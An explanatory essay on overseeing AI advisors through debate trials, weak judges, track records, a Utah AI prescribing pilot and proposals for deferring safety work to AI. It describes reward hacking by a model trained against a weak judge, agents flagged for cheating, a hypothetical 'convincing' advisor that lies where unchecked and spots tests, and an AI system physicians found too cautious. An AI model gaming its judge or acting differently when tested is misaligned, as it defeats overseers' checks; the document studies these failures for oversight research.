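| A single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but judges who ignored the debate and guessed would also have improved, from 41 to about 50 percent. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges ended up right, and people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The nine-point lead over the consultancy group, which had about 80 judges, could also be luck. The evidence for voting is stronger, perhaps because groups cancel out some individual mistakes. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another added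 nothing.

The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61 percent of judgments were right after the debate. Only 28 percent of judgments were made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but 75 percent of those were right. An overseer could use confidence to decide which answers need a second check, though one in four of the confident judgments was wrong.

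### AI systems as judges

People can't read a debate about every answer an AI system gives, so developers would like weaker AI models to do some of the judging. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent.

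The researchers also instructed some models to begin with a false general belief, to imitate a mistaken person. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent afterward. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent. Debate seems to have reinforced whatever belief this judge started with, although Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs.

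Discussion among copies of the same model sometimes led judges away from correct answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the correct answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had a wrong answer switched to the correct one only 18 percent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 19 and 26 percent. The mixed panels did better, as expected if copies of the same model tend to share mistakes.

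*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative to debate in which two AI consultants who disagree work together to find out why. The trial used questions that exactly one consultant had answered correctly, and judges who on their own were right only 11 to 26 percent of the time. Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and its advantage was most consistent for the weakest judges.

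Those gains should also be compared with simpler ways of choosing. Since exactly one consultant was right each time, a coin flip would pick the right one 50 percent of the time. On one set of very hard questions, the judge did best, at about 57 percent, when she was shown both consultants' reasoning without any discussion. In the pairs the trial studied, the better consultant was right in 60 to 70 percent of the disagreements. An overseer who knew which consultant that was could probably have done better by always following it.

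### Training a model against a weaker judge

Judging is harder when an advisor is trained on the judge's verdicts, because training also rewards the errors the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself, and the model it supervised soon overtook it.

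In the simpler version, the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of favorable votes. The reward kept rising during training, but after a while fewer answers were correct, because Alice was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

In the debate version, a second copy of the model, Bob, criticized Alice's solution before the judge voted, and received the share of votes that she didn't. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer than without Bob, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7 percent. The peak was 72.6 percent without Bob, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between those two.

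Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. They could see when Alice got worse because they had an answer key, which they used in training only for the comparison run. A developer without a key would see only the reward. In the simpler version, the reward kept rising while Alice's answers got worse, so the developer could not have used it to decide when to stop training.

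The judge favored longer criticisms, so in early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms kept getting longer and he won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they may keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. With an even weaker judge, the simpler version failed sooner, but adding a round in which Alice could reply to Bob compensated for the judge's weakness.

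### An advisor who is usually right

Many consultancy trials make the advisor argue for the wrong answer half the time, so that researchers can study equal numbers of right and wrong cases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, object that this design leaves out the situation that worries them most, in which the overseer knows that the advisor is usually right and stops looking for its mistakes.

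The design also sets a low bar. If the advisor is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 50 percent, so a method that raises her score to 65 percent looks like a success. But if a real advisor is right 75 percent of the time, she would do better by always agreeing with it than by using the method. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing new methods with *open consultancy*, in which the advisor argues for the answer it prefers. They knew of no published trial with human judges and a leading AI model as the advisor in which any method had beaten open consultancy.

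In the main study, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave their own probabilities for the two answers. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a last judgment. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

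The experiment treated all participants the same, except that half also received a list of six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. These participants were right 73 percent of the time and the others 74 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did slightly worse than the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting every answer. They must therefore have rejected at least as many correct answers as wrong ones.

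After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. One participant said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports a belief one already holds.

Even an unbiased overseer should become somewhat more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose a 20-minute search turns up a contradiction for one wrong answer in five and never for a right one. An empty search should then raise the odds that the answer is right from 3 to 1 to 3.75 to 1, or from 75 to 79 percent. She would be mistaken to treat an empty search as strong evidence when her searches rarely find anything. The research was of some use, since participants moved toward wrong answers less than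 toward right ones. But experts judged that only 39 percent of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to help a layperson find its errors.

In a preliminary experiment described in a longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about four problems each, one of which the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. People reached the right answer to that problem in 72 of the 192 cases and failed to in the other 120, or about 62 percent. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its answers or pieced together the right answer by asking in different ways.

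These people were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterward, compared with 75 percent for the model itself. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group did better on the questions the model got wrong, but its overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Contradictions may not be a reliable way to spot errors in later systems, because a better advisor could be wrong without contradicting itself.

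The longer version also describes ten people who did the main task with a search engine and no AI advice. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people with an advisor, and two others got 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to show that the advice lowered anyone's score.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both the chatbot and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they sent the chatbot no messages, and the more messages they exchanged with it, the less likely they were to be right. People may have achieved much of this simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the chatbot's. Someone who knows 30 percent of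 the answers, and uses a chatbot that is right on 70 percent of the rest, will score 79 percent without judging any arguments. This strategy stops helping once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

These results come from two simple methods, two-choice questions and models that are now old, so they don't rule out better results from longer debates or expert judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids part of the criticism because nobody has to defend an answer chosen to be false. A stronger model gives the answer, a critic examines it, and a weaker model judges. Debate helped the weaker judge give more accurate rewards. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. At a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often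 in every game as the stronger system improved.

### Learning from a fallible teacher

In all of these trials, the judge's mistakes end up in her verdicts. *Weak-to-strong generalization* is meant to avoid this by training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers, in the hope that it won't copy the errors. As *DC-W2S* (2026) recounts, Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a strong model can become more accurate than the weak one that supplied its training labels. The strong model already represents the subject better, and even imperfect labels can be enough to indicate which task to perform.

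Whether a student can outperform its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose she labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 200 wrong. If her mistakes are scattered at random, no simple rule will match her labels better than the truth, which matches 800 of them. A student that learns to say what is true will then be right every time, despite its teacher's mistakes. But if all 200 mistakes come from popular myths, the rule "say what most people believe" might match all 1,000 labels. A stronger student would be better able to learn that rule, and it would then repeat every mistake.

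Recent work tries to find the weak teacher's bad labels before training the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns when to trust the weak teacher, and reports that the student then performs almost as well as one that had a better teacher. *DC-W2S* selects useful examples from noisy labels about biological reasoning. Many earlier methods needed several teachers or repeated questions to the same one.

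*Easy-to-hard* training instead uses a reliable teacher. People train the model on problems they can mark correctly and then give it harder ones. The danger is similar, because "give the true answer" and "give the answer that the marker would accept" may lead to the same answers on every easy problem and differ only on the hard ones.

In a more practical version, one AI system does the alignment work on a slightly stronger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's score on an automated behavioral audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version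 Anthropic released.

This result is less informative about weak supervision than it may seem. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, so the supervisor was only slightly weaker. Also, although Sonnet 5 supplied ideas, the best data was determined using a separate audit rather than Sonnet 5's judgment.

### Ten measurable failures and 92 pairs of proposals

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program in August 2026 show most clearly why such a measurement matters. In one, AI systems outperformed experienced researchers at safety research, and in the other they did barely better than chance.

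The first experiment is the rest of the study by Chen and colleagues. They chose ten alignment failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and giving in to jailbreaks. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to train each failure out of a small open model. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It could repeat this cycle for up to two days.

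To guard against false success, the researchers hid the test questions from the agents, along with one entire benchmark for each failure. The best methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked toward only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because agents had rerun the same training in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reports.

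For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after about six hours on average. Giving new agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents in two ways. The people couldn't test an idea and improve it, and the agents' score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The check for side effects was also loose. The trained models became somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them, but the drops were too small to fail the test. Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and it can keep trying as long as something reliable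 scores its attempts.

Much of safety research has no such score. The second study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposed research projects is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60 percent of the time, while other researchers did so an estimated 77 percent of the time.

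Fable 5's score of 60 percent is barely distinguishable from chance on so few pairs. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60 percent on average. Fable 5 may still have done better than guessing, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it did more reasoning, and it improved similarly when it rated one proposal at a time. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

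Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, their accuracy rose by 17 points when the researchers removed the question.

The human figure is also uncertain. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent for the judgments they were most confident in after discussion. It reached 77 percent when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in ratings, a figure they estimated by combining ratings from different people. The researchers and Fable 5 may both have performed below their best. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about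 10 minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used little text to reason and couldn't search the web.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows which proposals were better. The 77 percent agreement between researchers is what one would expect if each were right about 87 percent of the time and they made mistakes independently. If they share mistakes, they could agree just as often and be right much less often. A model that avoided a shared mistake would then be marked wrong. *TASTE* can therefore show that a model judges like an expert, but it can't identify a model that judges better than experts do.

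*TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgment by its results instead. AI models and 24 human experts choose experiments and interpret them, while the same coding agent runs them all. The experts studied the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model can therefore outscore the experts, which it couldn't do on a benchmark that rewarded it for matching their preferences. But the method needs measurable results, and a forecast of the risks from future AI systems may not have any when the overseer has to decide.

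### When better advice leads to worse decisions

The most accurate advisor may not be the most useful one. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice improves an expert's decision only if it contradicts her, and that she has to spend time resolving the disagreement.

Suppose a doctor sees 80 common cases and 20 rare ones. Alone, she gets 76 of the common cases and 10 of the rare ones right. One advisor gets all the common cases right but only the same 10 rare ones as she does, for a total of 90. Another gets 60 common cases and 18 rare ones right, for a total of 78. If she takes advice only on rare cases, she still makes 86 correct decisions with the first advisor but makes 94 with the second, who is less accurate overall.

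Advice also affects how much the overseer checks for herself. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers were told to spend 20 minutes on each, but most overseers can decide not to check at all. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, the overseer can buy any amount of further information after hearing the advice, at a price that depends on how much it reduces her uncertainty. Advice then never makes her decisions worse on average if only two states of the world are possible. This result does not cover the earlier example of the $30 check, which had two possible answers but allowed her only a single all-or-nothing test at a fixed price.

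With three possible states, advice can do harm even if it is never wrong. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 if the patient has a mild illness (a 30 percent chance), 3 if the illness is severe (10 percent), and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment dangerous (60 percent). Not treating is always worth 0.

Without advice, the doctor pays for some tests and treats the patients who seem likely to benefit. Suppose an AI system tells her, with perfect accuracy, whether the illness is severe. If it is, she treats it. If it isn't, the chance of a mild illness is one in three, and she would need to be more than 75 percent sure that the patient has one before treating. The most she can now gain is 1, which isn't worth the cost of the tests, so she sends the patient home. Some patients with a mild illness whom she would have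 treated without the advice now go untreated.

| | No advice | AI identifies severe cases | AI identifies every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of her decisions | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average cost of tests | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The advice makes her decisions about 18 percent worse, but as with the $30 check, she comes out ahead because she saves the cost of the tests.

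More informative advice can therefore make decisions worse before it makes them better. If the system reports on severe illness for only some patients, the average value falls steadily from 0.36 toward 0.30 as it covers more of them. Once it covers everyone, it must also provide a complete diagnosis for about 21 percent of patients before the doctor's decisions are as good as they were without it. A developer who stopped before that point would have built a system that was accurate and popular with doctors but bad for patients.

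Advice can also draw an overseer's attention to the wrong distinctions. In another of the paper's examples, she sorts cases into four categories. Getting a case right is worth 30 in three serious categories and 5 in a routine one. Some of the advice makes the routine category look more likely, so she puts less effort into telling the serious ones apart. The average value of her decisions falls by about 0.6 percent. This can't happen if every category matters equally and the effort of getting information follows the standard measure of uncertainty, because no distinction is then more important than the others.

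Making advice easier to understand doesn't necessarily help. If reading the system's output takes enough effort, the overseer may ignore it and run her own tests. If the output is clearer, she may use it and skip the tests, even when they would have told her more. This isn't a risk if the advice includes everything that matters to her decision, but an overseer who can't check the advice may not know what it leaves out.

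## Track records and what they show about questions that have none

Researchers who test weak overseers have to know the right answers beforehand, but an overseer can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. By 2026, some AI systems had public records of predictions that anyone could compare with what happened.

### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has one of the best track records. Every storm provides a strong benchmark for it, the official forecast from the US National Hurricane Center, which people write after comparing many models. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compared the two for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6, 2026. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecast, by as much as 30 percent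 five days ahead, and predicted their strength about equally well.

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks the model first for Atlantic storm tracks in 2025 and the official forecast second. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* reports the center's finding that the model also beat the official forecast in the eastern Pacific that year, from 48 to 120 hours ahead. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

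These comparisons rest on fewer independent outcomes than they seem to. A storm that lasts ten days gets about 40 official forecasts, but if a model's prediction of the winds steering that storm is wrong, many of its forecasts will be wrong in the same way, so it is safer to count storms. By September 10, forecasters had named 14 storms in the eastern Pacific, most recently Norbert. With the Atlantic's storms added, Franklin's comparison probably covers about 20 storms, and fewer at five days because many storms don't last that long.

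Suppose the model did better on 15 of 20 storms. If the two forecasters were equally good, the model would do at least that well about 2 percent of the time. Counting each forecast separately, as 300 wins in 400, would put the chance below one in a trillion. Two good seasons in more than one ocean make luck a poor explanation, but they don't justify that much certainty.

A good record on one question may also be weak evidence of accuracy on a closely related one. In 2025 the European weather center's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting where storms would go, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than assuming the average for past storms. Its developers have since found a correction that would have cut those errors to about a third of their size.

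Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is from one run to the next, which matters to officials. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but at first its predictions jumped around between runs. The official forecast moved gradually east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. A governor can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and order it again, so the center accepts some extra error in return for steadier forecasts.

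### Elections, wars and the common cold

AI systems also forecast world events, where outcomes are fewer and take longer to arrive. In mid-2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed their performance. The best are ordinary language models with software that takes them through a long research process. On the forecasting site Metaculus, top professional forecasters scored about 36 points, and Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31. The AI systems were gaining about 0.9 points a month, which would bring them level with the professionals around the end of the year.

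Metaculus also runs a contest each season in which people and AI systems answer about 50 questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. Partway through the summer contest, that system was 40th, and only two of the people who led in the spring were still in the top ten.

Fifty questions are too few to rank good forecasters reliably. Suppose the true chance of yes is 70 percent on every question, and one forecaster always says 70 percent while another always says 60. The second will get the better logarithmic score in about 22 percent of fifty-question contests. The questions may also not be independent, since a single war can decide several of them.

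Betting can produce a much larger record. One founder told the blog's author that his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If the market's odds were right, a bettor would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying their money by that much. Such a gain would be strong evidence of skill in a bettor chosen in advance, but people mostly hear about the winners. If 10,000 people tried, the chance of at least one succeeding by luck could be as high as 16 percent.

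Most of these records come from questions that are resolved within months. The author also asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They answered 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human forecaster said 5 to 10. Nobody can score these forecasts for 14 years, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because all three forecasters may have relied on the same research and assumptions.

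He then asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, and got forecasts of 1 and 2.2 percent. His own movement is putting its money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside the range where the systems had proven reliable, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged his views. Lange's proposal to defer only within a proven domain would allow this. But nobody has marked exactly where the domain ends, so an overseer can use the same rule to dismiss any forecast she dislikes.

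### An AI system that prescribes acne treatment

Overseers can also build a record deliberately, by reviewing every answer at first and fewer later. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. As KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains, patients upload photographs of their faces, the system recommends a treatment, and the patients report their progress every week. The company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company relief from some state rules but does not endorse its system. The agreement bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the system's output causes.

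ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or one that the system has passed to a person.

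The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians 95 percent of the time, causes no serious adverse events, and gets written approval from the state.

An earlier Utah pilot of Doctronic's AI system for renewing existing prescriptions gives some idea of what the first stage can reveal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of them approved. Nolla's 95 percent target lies between those figures, so a system might pass or fail depending on how many physicians review each case.

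Physicians also thought Doctronic's system was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed to them for clinical reasons. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more. That may well be good for patients, but the more a company adjusts a system to match its reviewers, the weaker their later agreement is as evidence. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but little evidence of benefits, because most benefit measurements come in later phases.

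In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Officials declined because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first phase, but patients do not depend on the system's own judgment until the later phases.

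### What the schedule can detect

Reviewing 100 patients is enough to reveal a system that often makes mistakes physicians would recognize, but it's a less reliable way to tell whether a system meets the 95 percent target. Suppose the target applies to one decision for each of the first 100 patients. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 90 percent would reach the target by luck about 6 percent of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 95 percent would miss it about 38 percent of the time.

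Rare harms are harder to find. If physicians can't foresee a harm from the patient's record, they can't find it until it happens to somebody.

| How often the harm occurs | Chance of no case in 100 patients | Chance of no case in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A system that seriously harms one patient in a thousand would therefore probably get through both early stages without an incident. Missing such a risk matters less for acne creams than for chemotherapy, which is a good reason to start with acne. A one-year pilot could also miss harms that take years to appear.

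In the third stage, any one mistake has only a 10 percent chance of being in the sample, so on average reviewers would first see a new kind of mistake at about its tenth occurrence. Patients' reports will reveal some mistakes sooner, but patients and physicians may not realize that a different treatment would have worked better. *TASTE* scored AI models against experts' ratings, and a test of agreement like this can't reveal a mistake that the experts share.

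The sample supports conclusions about the prescriptions that nobody reviews. If physicians choose cases at random after the system has issued the prescriptions, their choice can't affect what it prescribed, and the other 90 percent should be about as good. But this holds only for the kinds of cases they sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to include patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in radiology. A sample of adults' acne prescriptions can't establish how well the system would do with younger patients or in radiology.

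### Two advisors with the same record

Suppose an overseer has asked an advisor many questions and later learned the answers. She now wants to know whether a plan for making AI systems safe would work, and she may never be able to check the answer. She assumes the advisor is one of three kinds. A *truthful* advisor gives the true answer to every question. A *convincing* advisor gives the true answer wherever people can check it, and elsewhere gives whatever answer they would find most convincing. A *guessing* advisor is right half the time. She starts with a 45 percent probability that the advisor is truthful, 5 percent that it is convincing and 50 percent that it is guessing.

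Every correct answer halves the odds that the advisor is guessing. It does nothing to the odds between the truthful and the convincing advisor, because both were certain to give that answer:

odds after = 9/1 × P(record | truthful) / P(record | convincing) = 9/1 × 1/1 = 9/1

| Correct answers so far | Truthful | Convincing | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 87% | 10% | 3% |
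| 10 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | almost 0 |

The record has doubled the probability that the advisor is truthful, but nearly all of that increase came from the first ten of the 1,000 answers. If she had begun by thinking the truthful and convincing advisors equally likely, even a million correct answers would have left her at 50 percent. Merging of opinions and the limit on an advisor's cumulative advantage don't help her, because both concern only outcomes that she sees.

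The overseer's doubt has a practical basis, although people could raise the same kind of doubt about almost anything. A bridge that has carried every truck so far might be one that will collapse next Tuesday, and the earlier crossings are no evidence against this. People ignore the possibility because they know of nothing that would make a bridge behave that way. Training on approval, however, could produce a convincing advisor without anyone intending it, because it rewards both kinds of advisor equally wherever reviewers judge correctly. The 5 percent figure may therefore be too low.

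### Evidence that would separate them

If checking the hard answers is difficult but possible, the overseer could check some of them at random after the advisor has given them. Suppose a team of specialists can settle one of her questions in six months, and she can have them settle ten out of several hundred. If a convincing advisor would give a false answer to one in five of the questions it expected nobody to check, each confirmed answer multiplies the odds that the advisor is truthful by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Ten confirmed answers raise those odds from 9 to 1 to about 84 to 1, while a single false answer would show that the advisor wasn't truthful.

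These late checks are much weaker evidence if false answers are rare. If a convincing advisor would lie on only one such question in a thousand, ten confirmed answers raise the odds that the advisor is honest by about 1 percent. The one lie might still be about a government's most important decision.

Learning how developers built the advisor could also change her odds. Her 9 to 1 was a guess about how often training produces each kind of advisor. Suppose developers train 20 systems by the same method, using reviewers who can judge only some of the subjects, and then have experts check the systems' answers on the rest. If 10 of the 20 give convincing but false answers on those subjects, she should move her odds closer to even. If all 20 are truthful, she can be more confident. She still has to assume that training affected the advisor the same way, even though it may be much more capable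 than those systems.

Some answers can be checked later. By 2040 people should have a better idea of whether colds have become rarer, and they can then judge AI systems by the forecasts those systems made in 2026. That test comes too late to help with a decision in 2026. Researchers could run a similar test sooner by training a system only on older information and asking it questions that people have answered since.

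### Greenblatt's tests for handing over safety work

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers the most demanding case, asking how people could hand almost all the work of managing AI risk to AI systems. The systems would do the safety research, develop their own successors and make strategic decisions, and people couldn't check much of this work. Greenblatt sets scheming aside as a separate problem and asks what else would have to go right.

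Greenblatt would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, roughly at the level of top human experts, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to align. They wouldn't need to be perfect, just good enough to make their successors more trustworthy and wiser, so that each generation could improve on the last. He calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists. Given a good start, he tentatively puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks at over 90 percent, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. Most of the difficulty is therefore in ensuring a good start.

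His tests are meant to use work that resembles the real task but that people can judge. Physicists know a great deal about string theory, for example, so developers could keep that research out of a system's training data and see how much progress the system makes by itself. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk have unpublished research on questions much like the ones the systems would face. A system couldn't have memorized those findings, so developers could see whether it reaches or improves on them. They could also give it small pieces of real safety work, or leave it an easy opportunity to cheat and see whether it does.

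Developers could also test the system on forecasting without having trained it to forecast. They would give it large resources and ask for the most accurate predictions it could make. To do well, it would have to choose its own methods and weigh unreliable evidence, as it would in strategic work. Developers could later check its predictions against events. This is a better test than a forecasting contest, because a system trained to win contests may have learned a skill that it applies nowhere else.

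All these tests leave a gap between the work people can judge and the work they can't. Greenblatt would try to measure how well good behavior on the first kind of work carries over to the second. Developers could train several versions of a system, some with careful reviewers and some with careless ones, and compare them on questions that only much better reviewers could judge. If the versions trained with careless reviewers did almost as well, the limits of human reviewers might not matter much. But suppose the versions were honest on 95 percent of tasks twice as hard as their reviewers could judge, 90 percent of tasks four times as hard and 80 percent of tasks eight times as hard. Given that decline, nobody should trust them on tasks a hundred times as hard. Greenblatt doesn't expect real measurements to be this tidy.

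He worries less about how long the work takes. If the systems would work for several months after the handover, developers could run a trial a fifth as long and would have to extrapolate only by a factor of five. But a system running 50 times as fast as a person could do several years' worth of work in that trial. On philosophical or strategic questions, people might need years to judge that work.

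Greenblatt thinks these tests would help developers improve their systems but would not provide a high level of assurance. People would have to judge some of the results, and their mistakes would become part of the standard. If developers kept changing the system until it passed, they might only be fitting it to the tests. He expects the process to be messy if developers have just a few months, and much easier if they have years.

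### Clymer's withheld discoveries

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research*, proposes testing a system on questions whose answers can now be checked. Developers would withhold everything written after 2020 from the system's training, then see whether it makes superhuman forecasts and finds the main results that researchers have published since. These would include alignment results from 2020 to 2025, perhaps the 2023 finding on weak-to-strong generalization among them.

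To train such systems, Clymer would have people grade how a system reasons instead of whether it agrees with them. Graders would assess how it changes its beliefs in response to evidence and whether it identifies important uncertainties. They would use questions they had no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment, and avoid topics like gun control. Several systems trained in slightly different ways would then study a question such as whether to release a new model, debate it and give a combined answer. He thinks a developer should defer if this process reaches better conclusions than people would, even if it retains some human biases.

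The withheld discoveries would be better evidence than experts' ratings, because researchers have had time to test them. They would also show whether the systems can do original work. They are less useful for telling a truthful system from a convincing one, since an honest system may fail to make a discovery. Developers would learn more from how often a system confidently gave a false answer. They would also have to keep the discoveries out of training, because a system trained until it found them might do no better on questions that are still open.

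Another limitation is the choice of discoveries. Researchers made and confirmed these within five years, so they probably come from the easier part of the field. A system could find every one of them and still be unreliable on a question that people have failed to answer for decades.

Clymer says his proposal fails if a system is badly misaligned from the start, for example because it aims more for approval than for truth. He hopes a group of systems that mostly do their jobs honestly could watch one another and correct any that drift. A commenter replied that training systems to look honest may leave them with unclear or unstable goals, and that a group of such systems won't necessarily correct one another.

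### When the advisor can recognize a test

A more specific objection is that a system might be able to tell questions people can grade from original research. One commenter on Clymer's proposal said that preventing this would require severely restricting what the system knows, which could make it useless for many kinds of research.

Suppose again that a convincing advisor would give a false answer to one in five of the questions it thought nobody could check. If it mistook every withheld discovery for an open question, ten correct answers would raise the odds in favor of the truthful advisor from 9 to 1 to about 84 to 1, as ten late checks did. If it instead recognized nine in ten of them as tests, it would answer 98 percent of them correctly. Each correct answer would multiply the odds by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and ten would raise them to just 11 to 1.

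Greenblatt suggests deceiving a system about some aspect of a test, or building a fake world for it, to see whether its behavior changes. This may work on systems that don't look for signs of a test. A more capable system might detect the deception, and developers might not know that it had. The fake world would also have to closely resemble the real work, which might involve thousands of copies of the system running for several months.

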